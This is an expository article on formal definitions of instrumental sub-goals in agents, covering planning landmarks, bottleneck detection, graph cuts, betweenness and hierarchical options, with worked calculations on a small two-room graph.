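# Formal definitions and measures of instrumental sub-goals in agents

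## What a sub-goal is and how agents are modelled

A sub-goal is an outcome or state that an agent pursues because it serves a further goal. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Writers on AI safety often call a sub-goal an "instrumental goal" and contrast it with a final goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake. The idea is easy to state in words but harder to turn into a definition that a computer can apply, and researchers in reinforcement learning, information theory, cognitive science and causal modelling have produced very different definitions.

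### The plain idea

The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defines a sub-goal as an event E that an agent tries to bring about for the sake of some other goal G. In his example, you want to drink milk, so you need to drive to the store, so you need to be inside your car, so you need to open the car door. The definition leaves open whether E must actually help bring about G or whether the agent need only believe that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a case where this matters, in which a woman who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin and sets about mixing the petrol with tonic. Her reasoning is coherent, but the mixing will not get her the drink she wants.

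"Sub-goal" describes a role that a state plays, and the same state can play more than one role. Being inside the car is a sub-goal of driving to the store, and it is also the goal that opening the door serves. Something that serves a sub-goal does not always serve the goal above it. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Kenny has to bake a loaf and a cake. Baking a giant loaf would give him a loaf, but it would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake.

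Chains of sub-goals end in final goals. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the difference between final and instrumental value by treating reality as a web of events linked by cause and effect. You can usually judge an event's final value from that event alone, but its instrumental value depends on what comes after, so instrumental values cannot simply be added up across events. For example, if the milk is worth 10 to you, getting into the car and reaching the store are each worth up to 10 because they lead to the milk, but the whole trip yields 10, not 30.

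Instrumental value also disappears when the link to the goal breaks, and psychologists use this to test whether an animal is pursuing a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes experiments in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers take that as evidence that it was pursuing a goal; a rat that keeps going there is acting from habit.

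People can disagree about which goals are final. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a hedonist may treat happiness as the final goal, while a deontologist may choose acting in accordance with a moral law, so the answer depends on "philosophical starting points". Formal work avoids this dispute because the modeller specifies what the agent is after, and "final" then means final within the model.

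The phrase "for the sake of" covers several relations. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, playing one measure is part of playing the sonata, registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts all of these as means to an end, along with steps that only raise the chance of success. A means also does not have to be necessary. Driving to the store is a means of getting milk even if you could borrow some from a neighbour, so a definition of sub-goals that required strict necessity would exclude it.

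*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (Fourie, 2025) leans towards treating sub-goals as necessary conditions. It uses Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, under which certain enabling conditions become required if something pursues an end in an environment over a long period. On this reading, the sub-goal follows from the end and the environment, whatever the agent has in mind.

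A definition must also exclude side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Bob foresees the loss of the car but does not intend it, since it does nothing for him. A harder case is a dentist who believes that she cannot pull a tooth without causing pain. Every way of reaching her goal involves pain, but she may still intend only the extraction and the use of her instruments.

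### Where definitions part company

Formal accounts disagree about which things are sub-goals, and even about what kind of thing can be one. A sub-goal may be a place in an environment, a fact that has to hold at some time, or a value of a variable in a causal graph. In some work, the task specifies the sub-goals. For example, *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a sequential goal as a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. In the harder case, which is more common in the literature on sub-goal discovery, the task specifies only the final goal, and a method has to find the sub-goals.

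Accounts also differ on whether being a sub-goal is a matter of degree. Some classify each state as a sub-goal or not. Others give it a score, in bits or in steps of computation saved, which allows ranking but leaves the user to choose a cut-off. If two scores have no common unit, one can compare how they rank the states but not the sizes of the scores.

Whether a state is a sub-goal may depend on the environment, the set of tasks or the agent. One can test each by changing it and holding the other two fixed. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho et al., 2022) varied the agent's planning method on the same grid, with the same start and goal. Stopping at the midpoint reduced the search effort for two systematic search algorithms but not for a random walk, because a random walk may well reach the goal without passing through the midpoint. If sub-goals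 exist to save planning effort, then which states are sub-goals depends partly on how the agent plans.

A more sceptical answer is that it depends partly on the observer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it describes, and is not an objective measure. That may be right, and it would also apply to sub-goals. Even so, once someone has fixed the model, the score of a state within it is a definite mathematical result, though whether the model suits the agent remains open.

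### Markov decision processes

Most of the definitions rest on one model of an agent and its surroundings, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods by which agents find reusable skills, defines an MDP by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a). Each p(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action.

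A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. As the agent follows its policy it collects rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and its return is the discounted sum

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourth move counts for 0.9³, or 0.729. With γ = 0.5 it counts for 0.125, so a low γ makes for an impatient agent. The value of a state, v(s), is the return the agent can expect from there under its policy, and it obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

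v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent expects on the next move plus the discounted value of the state that move leads to. This recursion formalizes instrumental value, because a state that gives no reward itself still has value if it leads to one that does.

Within an MDP, the agent's goal is the reward function. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 is meaningful only through the way summed rewards rank one policy against another. They also report that, in any finite environment, there is at least one way to divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that rewards depending only on the latest experience cannot express. No such reward makes every acceptable policy worth more, from the start state, than every unacceptable one. Goals of the form "reach this state as soon as you can" can be expressed, using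 a reward on arrival and a discount, and they are the goals that matter most in what follows.

An MDP contains states, actions and rewards, but does not define sub-goals. Anyone who calls a state a sub-goal has to define the term using those elements.

### Goals that vary

A single MDP describes a single task, but several accounts of sub-goals need many tasks. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) assumes a family of MDPs that share one transition graph and differ in their goals, just as a building's layout stays the same whichever office you are looking for. *What do You Want to do Today?* (van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) treats the goal as a random variable G, drawn from a finite set. The goal stays fixed until the agent achieves or abandons it. The policy becomes π(a|s,g), the probability of an action given the state and the goal, and each goal has its own reward function.

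The goal can come from outside the agent, as when a master chooses a dog's goal, or from the agent itself, as with a hungry predator. Van Dijk and colleagues do not claim that the agent explicitly represents the goal. They require only that its behaviour can differ from goal to goal.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats the probabilities attached to the goals as those held by whoever would infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, and stresses that every information quantity involving the goal depends on them. Changing these probabilities changes the number of bits, even if the agent acts exactly as before.

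### Entropy and mutual information

Bits here have the meaning that Claude Shannon gave them in 1948. The entropy of a random variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A courier who may have to deliver to any of four rooms, all equally likely, has a goal with an entropy of 2 bits. With only two rooms, one of them 90 per cent likely, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits.

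Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. If two of the four rooms are down the left corridor and two are down the right, someone who learns which corridor the courier needs still has two possible rooms to choose between, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information between the corridor and the room is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. This quantity is symmetric. If the courier always turns towards the correct room, an onlooker learns 1 bit about the goal from the turn, and the courier needed 1 bit about the goal to make it. If the courier turned left whatever the address, an onlooker would learn nothing about the goal and the courier would not need to know it, so the mutual information would be zero.

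Work on goals often uses the conditional mutual information I(G;A|S), because the sensible action also depends on the agent's state. This is the information that goal and action share once the state is known, averaged over states. It is zero in a corridor with one way out, where the goal doesn't affect the action. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) expresses the same quantity as the average divergence between the distribution of actions in a state given a particular goal and the distribution of actions in that state across all goals.

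### The two-room graph

An environment with seven states is enough to try out these ideas. The left room contains L1, L2 and a mouth, LM. The right room contains R1, R2 and a mouth, RM. A doorway, D, joins the two mouths.

```
L1             R1
|  \         /  |
|   LM--D--RM   |
|  /         \  |
L2             R2
```

There are eight edges: L1–L2, L1–LM, L2–LM, LM–D, D–RM, RM–R1, RM–R2 and R1–R2. The agent can cross each edge in either direction. An action is a choice of neighbouring state, and the move always succeeds and takes one step. A task is an ordered pair of different states, a start and a goal, and all 42 pairs are equally likely.

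The graph is a simplified variant of the Two Rooms task that Klissarov and colleagues use to explain bottlenecks. There is exactly one shortest path between any two states, so there is exactly one best way to reach each goal from any state. The graph is also symmetric, so swapping left and right, or L1 and L2, changes only the labels. Any measure that uses only the graph and the 42 tasks must therefore score the four inner states (L1, L2, R1 and R2) equally and the two mouths equally. The rankings from such measures can differ only in how they order the inner states, the mouths and the doorway.

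Value alone is not enough to rank sub-goals. If the goal is R1, with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the values along the shortest path are 0.729 at L1, 0.81 at LM, 0.9 at D and 1 at RM. They increase by the same factor at each move, so they do not distinguish the doorway, D, from its neighbours.

In this example, the doorway's importance as a sub-goal depends on both the environment and the agent's tasks. If there were a hole in the wall between L1 and R1, the doorway would lose much of its importance. If the wall were intact but every start and goal were in the same room, no shortest path would use the doorway. The graph alone does not represent the agent's beliefs or inner workings, so accounts that depend on those need to add something to it.

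### Seven accounts

In the simplest account, a sub-goal is a bottleneck, a state that connects parts of an environment that are otherwise only weakly connected. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a sub-goal is the target of an option, a temporally extended action with rules for where it may start, which actions to take and when it ends. For van Dijk and colleagues, an agent reaches a sub-goal when its actions start to depend on information about the goal that its earlier actions did not use. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020) treats sub-goals as the stopping points that let an agent plan with little computation and still do the task well. Ward and colleagues look for the outcomes that give an agent its reason to act. If a different action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome, it would be just as good for the agent. *Instrumental convergence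 and power-seeking* (2026) examines work on states and resources that are useful for a wide range of final goals. A sub-goal may also be a state inside the agent, as in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), where a program stores each goal as an explicit data structure and removes it when it finds that it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it.

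## Sub-goals as states that paths must pass through

On the two-room graph, an agent that starts at L1 must go through the doorway, D, to reach R1, however it plans and whatever its reason for wanting R1. The same is true if it wants R2 or RM, and anyone with the map can work this out. If every route to a goal crosses some state, then reaching that state is a means to that goal and to any other goal that lies beyond the state. This is the best argument for identifying sub-goals from the structure of an environment. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, add that such a state stays useful when the rewards change, since getting to the doorway helps with any task in the other room.

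In classical planning, a sub-goal must lie on every route to the goal. Reinforcement learning research has mostly weakened this condition to most routes or most short routes.

### Landmarks

Classical planning describes a state as a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the agent can take it, and it makes some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing all the goal facts. Porteous, Sebastia and Hoffmann, in *On the Extraction, Ordering, and Usage of Landmarks in Planning*, define a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every plan that solves the task. The initial facts and the goals are trivially landmarks, so the interesting landmarks are the ones in between.

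For the task of getting from L1 to R1, the landmarks are LM, D and RM. L2 and R2 are not landmarks because the agent can step directly from L1 to LM and from RM to R1.

A landmark can be a fact about the state as well as a place. In the paper's main example, blocks A, B and C are on a table and block D is on C. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. Every plan has to clear C and then pick it up, so "C is clear" and "the arm is holding C" are both landmarks.

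Landmarks also come in an order. If every plan makes one landmark true before another, Porteous and colleagues call the order natural. For example, C must be clear before the arm can hold it, just as the agent must reach LM before D. They call a second kind of order, which avoids wasted effort, weakly reasonable. The agent could begin by putting B on D, which achieves one of the two goals, but D is still on top of C, so the agent would have to take B off again to get at C. "C is clear" therefore comes before "B is on D", although a plan that does it the other way round would still work. Formally, fact X comes before fact Y if, starting from the nearest states in which Y has just become true and X is still false, every plan that achieves X has to undo Y on the way. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, by Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, developed the ordering of landmarks further.

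Deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. The proof takes any planning task and adds a bypass to the goal that requires making a new fact L true. If the original task has no solution, every plan uses the bypass and L is a landmark, but if it has one, some plan avoids L and L is not a landmark. A program that could recognise landmarks could therefore tell whether any planning task has a solution, which is known to be PSPACE-hard.

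Porteous and colleagues get round this by relaxing the task. To test a fact L, they remove every action that makes L true, and they let the remaining actions make facts true but never false. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether this relaxed task has a solution. If it has none, L is a landmark. If it has one, L may still be a landmark, because a solution to the relaxed task can fail in the real one. On a map, the test misses no landmarks, because ignoring deletions only means that the agent counts as being everywhere it has been, which opens no new routes. Without the moves into D, an agent starting at L1 can reach only L1, L2 and LM.

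Running the test on every fact would be slow, so the method first collects candidates by working backwards from the goals. For each goal, it keeps the preconditions shared by all the actions that could first achieve it. These become new goals, and the process repeats. A road map in the paper shows why the candidates need checking. City A connects to city D through E, and also by a longer road through B and C. The backward search covers only the first way of reaching D, so E becomes a candidate. The relaxed test then rejects E, because the agent can still reach D through B and C.

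To measure how much landmarks help a planner, Porteous and colleagues split each task into smaller ones, repeatedly asking the planner to achieve any landmark whose predecessors it had already achieved. On one large delivery task, the FF planner's time fell from 101 seconds to about 6, but its plan grew from 244 steps to 294 because the planes carried the packages between airports one at a time. On the largest of five grid puzzles, the time rose from 28 seconds to 390, and with landmarks, FF ran into dead ends on three Freecell deals that it had solved without them. Even so, landmarks became part of mainstream planning. Richter and Westphal (2010) describe LAMA, a planner that uses landmarks to estimate how far a state is from the goal and that won a track of the 2008 International Planning Competition.

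Landmarks are both too narrow and too broad to define sub-goals. They are too narrow because a state is not a landmark if even one route avoids it. On the road map, an agent that heads for E in order to reach D has E as a sub-goal, yet E is not a landmark. Richter and Westphal's version helps a little because it allows a landmark to be a logical formula, such as "at E or at B", which is true at some point on every route from A to D. This formula describes what the agent must do, but it doesn't identify which of the two cities the agent is heading for.

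The definition of a landmark is too broad because it includes unavoidable side effects. If a dentist cannot pull a tooth without causing pain, the patient's pain is a landmark. The backward search leaves out the pain because it proposes only facts that are preconditions of some later action, and pain is not a precondition of anything the dentist does. A fact needed for a later step seems closer to the ordinary idea of a sub-goal than one that is merely unavoidable.

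### States that successful attempts share

A learning agent often has no list of actions with preconditions. It has a record of what happened when it tried things. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for sub-goals in such records. Their idea was that a bottleneck should turn up in the attempts that reached the goal and be missing from the ones that failed. Klissarov and colleagues write the score of a state s as

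DD(s) = ∏ P(s∈τ) over successful attempts τ × ∏ [1 − P(s∈τ)] over failed attempts τ

where P(s∈τ) is the number of times s appears in the attempt divided by the attempt's length. States that score above a threshold become sub-goals.

Suppose an agent on the two-room graph is trying to get from L1 to R1. One attempt succeeds by the path L1, LM, D, RM, R1. Another wanders through L1, L2, LM, L2, L1 and runs out of time. D is one of the five states in the successful attempt and never appears in the failed one, so its score is 1/5 × 1 = 0.2. LM scores 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.16 because it is also one of the five states in the failed attempt. L2 scores zero because it never appears in the successful attempt. The ranking looks sensible so far, although RM and the goal, R1, tie with D.

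A second failed attempt, in which the agent reaches the doorway and turns back (L1, LM, D, LM, L2), lowers D's score to 0.16 and leaves RM's at 0.2. The score changes even though the building does not, because it depends on the agent's past attempts. A doorway where the agent often turned back therefore scores lower than the square behind it.

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, raise two further objections. The agent has to succeed at least once, and usually many times, before the method can start. The method also overlooks bottlenecks elsewhere in the environment that would matter for other goals, because all the successful attempts end at the same goal. Stolle and Precup answered the second objection in 2002 by counting the states that an agent visits repeatedly while solving many tasks with different starts and goals. But their method needs the best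 policy for each of those tasks, so the agent has to learn a lot before it finds a single sub-goal. Arumugam, Fan and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series*, still define bottlenecks in almost the same terms as the original idea.

### Graph cuts

Another approach treats states as the points of a graph and looks for the place where the graph is easiest to split in two. *Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) introduced an algorithm in which the agent builds this graph from its experience and divides the states into two blocks, one containing the start and the other the goal. The value of a cut is the total transition probability on the edges from the first block to the second. The best cut has the lowest value, and a standard algorithm finds it in polynomial time. The states on the far side of the cut become sub-goals.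 The paper reports faster learning, particularly in the early stages.

There are two best cuts from L1 to R1, both with a value of 1. One severs the edge from LM to D, and the other severs the edge from D to RM. The sub-goal is D or RM, depending on which cut the algorithm returns.

Minimum cuts also have a bias. In a large open grid, the cheapest thing to cut off may be a single corner square, which has only two neighbours. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto avoid this with the normalised cut, which takes the size of the two blocks into account:

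NCut(A,B) = cut(A,B)/vol(A) + cut(B,A)/vol(B)

Here cut(A,B) is the number of moves the agent has made from block A to block B, and vol(A) is the number of moves it has made from any state in A. The first term estimates the probability that an agent in A will leave A on the next step, and the second does the same for B. A low total means the agent tends to stay in its current block.

If the agent has made each of the 16 possible moves on the two-room graph exactly once, the cut between LM and D has a value of 1/7 + 1/9, or about 0.25. The cut between D and RM has the same value, and no other cut has a lower one. D borders both of these cuts, while LM and RM border one each, so a method that repeats the procedure and counts how often each state borders a cut would rank D first.

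Their algorithm, L-Cut, works roughly this way, but it cuts small graphs made from the agent's recent experience. The paper gives an example of how cutting the whole graph can fail. A shortcut is added to an ordinary grid, joining two squares that are far apart. Both squares are clearly worth knowing about, but the best cut of the full grid also has 20 other squares along it. A graph of the agent's last few hundred moves is much more likely to show two clumps of squares joined only by the shortcut.

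The L-Cut experiment used a grid of two rooms. The agent began each episode at a random square in the west room, and its goal was the southeast corner of the grid. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in a random direction otherwise. L-Cut processed 500 moves at a time and accepted a cut only if its value was below 0.05. The graph of two three-state rooms would fail this threshold because a wandering agent would soon leave such small rooms. In each of 50 trials, L-Cut identified exactly one sub-goal, which was the doorway in 34 trials and a square next to it in the other 16. A comparison agent that picked about as many sub-goals at random got little benefit from them.

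### Betweenness

Şimşek and Barto argue that cuts pick up the important property only indirectly. What makes a doorway useful, in their view, is that it lies between many starting points and many destinations. They measure this with betweenness, which they take from the study of social networks:

b(v) = Σ [σₛₜ(v)/σₛₜ] wₛₜ

The sum runs over all pairs of a start s and a destination t, neither of which is v. Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. If there are three shortest paths and v is on one of them, the pair contributes 1/3 before weighting. The weight wₛₜ sets how much the pair counts, and setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary betweenness.

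On the two-room graph, each state has six others, which form 15 pairs if we count each pair once, since every path works in both directions. D lies on the shortest path for every pair with one state in each room, so it scores 3 × 3 = 9. LM lies between L1 or L2 and any of D, RM, R1 and R2, so it scores 2 × 4 = 8, and RM also scores 8 by symmetry. The inner states lie on no shortest path between two other states, so they score 0.

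| State | Landmark between L1 and R1 | Best normalised cuts it borders | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | yes | 2 | 9 |
| LM, RM | yes | 1 each | 8 |
| L2, R2 | no | 0 | 0 |
| L1, R1 | start and goal | 0 | 0 |

Here, a state's betweenness equals the number of pairs for which it is a landmark. D is a landmark for exactly the 9 pairs that it lies between, and each mouth is a landmark for its 8. The two measures differ when a longer path avoids the state. On the road map, E is on the only shortest path from A to D, so that pair counts fully toward E's betweenness even though E is not a landmark for it.

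Şimşek and Barto define a sub-goal as a local maximum, a state with higher betweenness than its immediate neighbours, rather than using a fixed threshold. By this rule, D is the only sub-goal on the two-room graph. In their own two-room grid, however, the sub-goals were the two squares on either side of the doorway, which had slightly higher betweenness than the doorway.

Counting pairs of states explains the difference. Suppose that each room has n states, including its mouth. The doorway lies on the shortest paths between n² pairs. A mouth lies on the shortest paths between the n − 1 other states in its room and the n + 1 states beyond it, which gives n² − 1 pairs, plus any pairs within its room that have a shortest path through it. On the two-room graph, L1 and L2 are neighbours, so no shortest path within the room uses the mouth, and the doorway's count is higher by one. Removing the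 edge between L1 and L2 adds a pair to the mouth's count, and both counts are then 9. In a larger room, several pairs of squares will have a shortest path through the mouth, so the mouth's count will be higher. I don't think this matters much, since an agent that reaches the mouth is one step from the doorway, but the exact location of the sub-goal does depend on the room's layout.

Sub-goals of this kind can be steps in a task as well as places. In a simulated taxi task, the highest local maxima were the states in which the taxi delivers its passenger. Others included the states in which it reaches the waiting passenger and two squares where the streets narrow. The resulting skills closely resembled those that researchers had written by hand.

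Şimşek and Barto tested whether such states help a learner by comparing three agents in the two-room grid. The first had only single moves (north, south, east and west), which went the intended way with probability 0.8. The second also had ready-made skills for reaching the local maxima of betweenness, and the third had the same number of skills for reaching randomly selected states. Each agent faced 100 tasks with random goals, receiving 1 for reaching the goal and losing 0.001 for every move. The agent with betweenness skills needed far fewer steps than the agent with only single moves. Random skills helped in some environments, but much less, which rules out the explanation that any set of skills would have worked as well. The experiment shows that these states are useful sub-goals for a learner, but not that agents left to themselves aim at them.

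Computing betweenness requires the whole graph and takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of edges. Şimşek and Barto sketch a method that needs less computation. The agent looks for local maxima of betweenness on small graphs of its recent moves and keeps the states that are maxima often enough. Klissarov and colleagues list scale as an open problem for bottleneck methods, since most of them need an explicit graph of separate states. They add that, with a few exceptions, researchers do not understand well how aiming at bottlenecks helps an agent earn more reward or plan faster.

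### Environments without a bottleneck

An empty three-by-three room has no bottleneck, because an agent can go around any square. No task in it therefore has a landmark between its start and its goal. Betweenness is still about 10.7 for the middle square, 5 for the squares at the middle of each side, and 1.3 for the corners. The middle square is a local maximum, so the rule makes it a sub-goal, even though an agent can travel between any two other squares without entering it.

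The middle square's lower score is a sign that it is less of a bottleneck than D. There are 28 pairs of other squares, and the middle square carries 38 per cent of the possible traffic between them, compared with 60 per cent for D on the two-room graph. The rule ignores this difference because it compares a state only with its neighbours.

The measure does worse on a ring. If the roads on the five-city map run both ways, every city lies between exactly one pair of others and scores 1. Şimşek and Barto define a sub-goal as a state that scores higher than its neighbours, so the ring has no sub-goals. In their examples they also accept ties, which would make every city a sub-goal. Cuts can be misleading too. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto point out that a short walk around a plain square grid can produce a graph with a convincing cut in it. They therefore look for cuts that recur, because a false bottleneck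 is unlikely to appear repeatedly in the same place.

Differences in the penalty for moving can also create a bottleneck, even where the connections between states show none. Şimşek and Barto built an open grid in which moves from some squares carried a penalty of 0.001 and moves from others a penalty of 0.1. The low-penalty routes passed through two small regions that worked like doorways. Betweenness found these regions because it can measure a path's length by its total penalty. Graph partitioning could not find them because their squares were no less connected than the others.

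### Chance and opponents

Şimşek and Barto draw an edge between two states whenever some action has any chance of leading from one to the other. An action that moves the agent between L1 and R1 one time in a thousand, and otherwise leaves it in place, would therefore add an edge to the two-room graph. D would no longer be a landmark, because the agent could avoid it. If every edge counts as one step, D's betweenness would fall from 9 to 2, while L1 and R1 would each rise from 0 to 4, the highest scores on the graph.

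A real hole in the wall would justify that change, but a transition that happens once in a thousand attempts does not. Weighting the new edge by the thousand attempts it takes on average would put D back at 9. Q-Cut does not need this correction because it adds up probabilities, so the value of its best cut would rise only from 1 to 1.001.

When an agent does not fully control what happens, a sub-goal may have to be a set of states rather than a single state. In noughts and crosses, Şimşek and Barto's agent played against a program that completed a row if it could, blocked the agent's row if it had to, and otherwise moved at random. Şimşek and Barto used betweenness to identify ten positions from which the agent could set up a fork (two threats at once), which any human player would recognise as a sub-goal. But a separate skill for reaching each position was of little use, because the opponent's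 moves usually made that position unreachable. They instead defined one skill that aimed at any of the ten.

### Bottlenecks that the agent has no reason to cross

If everything the agent ever wants is in the left room, it never has a reason to go to D, yet D still scores 9. The landmark definition avoids this mistake because it applies to one start and one goal at a time, and D is not a landmark for any task within the left room.

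The weights in betweenness address this problem. Şimşek and Barto include them so that the pairs of states that matter to the agent can count for more. In noughts and crosses, they gave a weight of 1 to paths that ended in a win for the agent and 0 to all others, which gave the forks the highest scores. If the agent's tasks all lie within the left room, every other pair gets a weight of 0, so D scores 0. If its tasks all run from L1 or L2 to the doorway, D is the final goal and only LM has a positive score.

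This repair works, but computing the score now requires knowing the agent's final goals and how often each one comes up, as well as having a map. A designer who sets the tasks will know this, but an outsider watching the agent may not.

The weights can also remove the doorway's lead. Suppose the agent always starts at L1 or L2 and always wants R1 or R2. Its four journeys all pass through LM, D and RM, so the three states score 4 each. D's lead in the unweighted count came entirely from journeys that begin or end at a mouth.

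## Sub-goals as targets of reusable skills in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Şimşek and Barto's agent needed fewer steps because it had skills for reaching the states with high betweenness. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act through such skills, suggests another definition, in which a sub-goal is whatever a reusable skill is meant to reach. A sub-goal is good if having the skill helps the agent learn or plan. By this definition, a square in the middle of an open floor would be as good a sub-goal as a doorway if a skill for reaching the square were equally useful.

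### Options

The standard formal version of a skill is the option, which has three parts:

o = ⟨I, π, β⟩

I is the set of states in which the option may start. The policy π chooses actions while the option runs, and β(s) is the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in state s. On the two-room graph, an option for reaching the doorway could start at L1, L2 or LM. Its policy moves the agent from L1 or L2 to LM, and from LM to D. The option stops with probability 1 at D and 0 everywhere else. A single move also counts as an option that always stops after one step.

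A higher-level policy chooses among the options and the single moves. To get from L1 to R1, an agent with the doorway option makes three decisions instead of four: run the option, step to RM, and step to R1. If the agent always lets an option run until it stops, its decisions take different amounts of time to carry out, and the model is called a semi-Markov decision process.

The definition of an option doesn't mention a sub-goal. One usually comes in when a designer or an algorithm has to decide what the option's policy should do. Klissarov and colleagues describe a common solution, which is to give each option a reward of its own, separate from the reward for the task. For a target state b, this sub-goal reward can be as simple as

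rᵇ(s) = 1 if s = b, and 0 otherwise

The agent learns the option's policy by maximising this reward, and discounting makes it prefer short routes to b. A sub-goal is then whatever the agent receives the option's reward for achieving, and it does not have to be a place. In one of their examples, a robot's sub-goal is to be holding an object.

Klissarov and colleagues also describe a general loop for discovering options. The agent collects experience, uses it to choose objectives for its options, trains an option for each objective, and improves the higher-level policy that selects among them. It then repeats these steps with better data. The robot would identify grasping as a useful objective, train a grasping skill that can start when an object is within reach, and then learn when grasping helps with the task. Methods for finding bottlenecks are used in the step that chooses objectives, and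 most of the other steps can stay the same if a different method is used there.

### What a skill saves, and what it costs

Planning by value iteration shows how an option can save computation. Value iteration starts with a value of zero for every state. In each sweep, it replaces every state's value with the best available sum of immediate reward and the next state's discounted value, using values from the previous sweep. The planner can treat an option as a single action if it has a model of the option, which gives the expected discounted reward while the option runs and the discounted probability of stopping in each state. From L1, the doorway option takes two steps to reach D and earns no reward on the way, so with γ = 0.9 its model gives a reward of zero and a discounted probability of 0.9², or 0.81, of stopping at D.

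Suppose that R1 is the goal, with a reward of 1 on arrival. The states receive their values in this order:

| Sweep | Single moves only | With the doorway option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RM and R2: 1 | RM and R2: 1 |
| 2 | D: 0.9 | D: 0.9 |
| 3 | LM: 0.81 | LM: 0.81; L1 and L2: 0.729 |
| 4 | L1 and L2: 0.729 | no change |

With single moves, L1 gets a value only after LM does. The option saves one sweep because it updates L1 directly from the doorway's value. The saving grows with distance from the doorway. If L1 were 20 steps away instead of two, the option would cut the number of sweeps from 22 to 3.

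Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of calculation to define a useful option as one that gives the highest total of all the choices in at least one state, and so affects planning. The doorway option meets this definition at L1 in the third sweep.

But the planner also has to evaluate each option. The six states other than the goal offer 14 single moves, so four sweeps without options take 56 evaluations. With the doorway option available at L1, L2 and LM, planning takes three sweeps of 17 evaluations, or 51 in total. If the option can also start at RM and R2, the total is 57, one more than without the option. An option for reaching L2 would not save any sweeps, so making it available in the other five non-goal states would raise the total to 76.

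Options also change how an agent explores, and the same sub-goal can help with one task and hinder another. An agent that moves at random from L1 takes 26.7 steps on average to find R1. If it picks at random from its single moves and an option that leads to the doorway from any other state, the average falls to 20.2. But if the goal is L2, next to L1, the average rises from 5.3 steps to 11, because the option keeps taking the agent to the doorway.

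Klissarov and colleagues warn that a poorly matched set of skills can slow learning or lead to worse policies. An agent can always carry out the best policy with single actions, so skills cannot raise the best return it could achieve. They can help only by making a good policy easier to find, and an agent that has to rely on them may be unable to carry out the best one. For example, a skill for opening doors saves a robot from learning the movements, but it may fail on a stuck door that has to be pushed and jiggled.

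Klissarov and colleagues note that finding options can take more experience and computation than solving the original task directly. The effort is more likely to be worthwhile for an agent that will face many tasks and can reuse the skills. Whether a state is a good sub-goal can therefore depend on how many tasks the agent still has ahead of it, which can't be determined from a map of the environment.

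### Skills with no single target state

An option's reward does not have to pay for reaching one particular state. Eigenoptions reward the agent for moving in a direction. They come from the successor representation, a matrix that records how often an agent can expect to visit each state from each other state, with later visits discounted:

Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, not the option's start set, and P holds the transition probabilities under the agent's current policy. An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every state in a pattern that the matrix only rescales. Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, give the reward for moving from s to s′, which in a small environment amounts to

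rᵉ(s,s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

where e(s) is the eigenvector's number for state s.

For an agent that moves at random on the two-room graph, the leading eigenvector has the same value in every state, so it gives no reward. The next eigenvector can be written with −1 at L1 and L2, −0.76 at LM, 0 at D, 0.76 at RM and 1 at R1 and R2. An option that maximises the resulting reward goes from the left room through the doorway, D, to the far end of the right room. The moves into and out of D earn the most, 0.76 each, but D is not the option's target because the option does not stop there.

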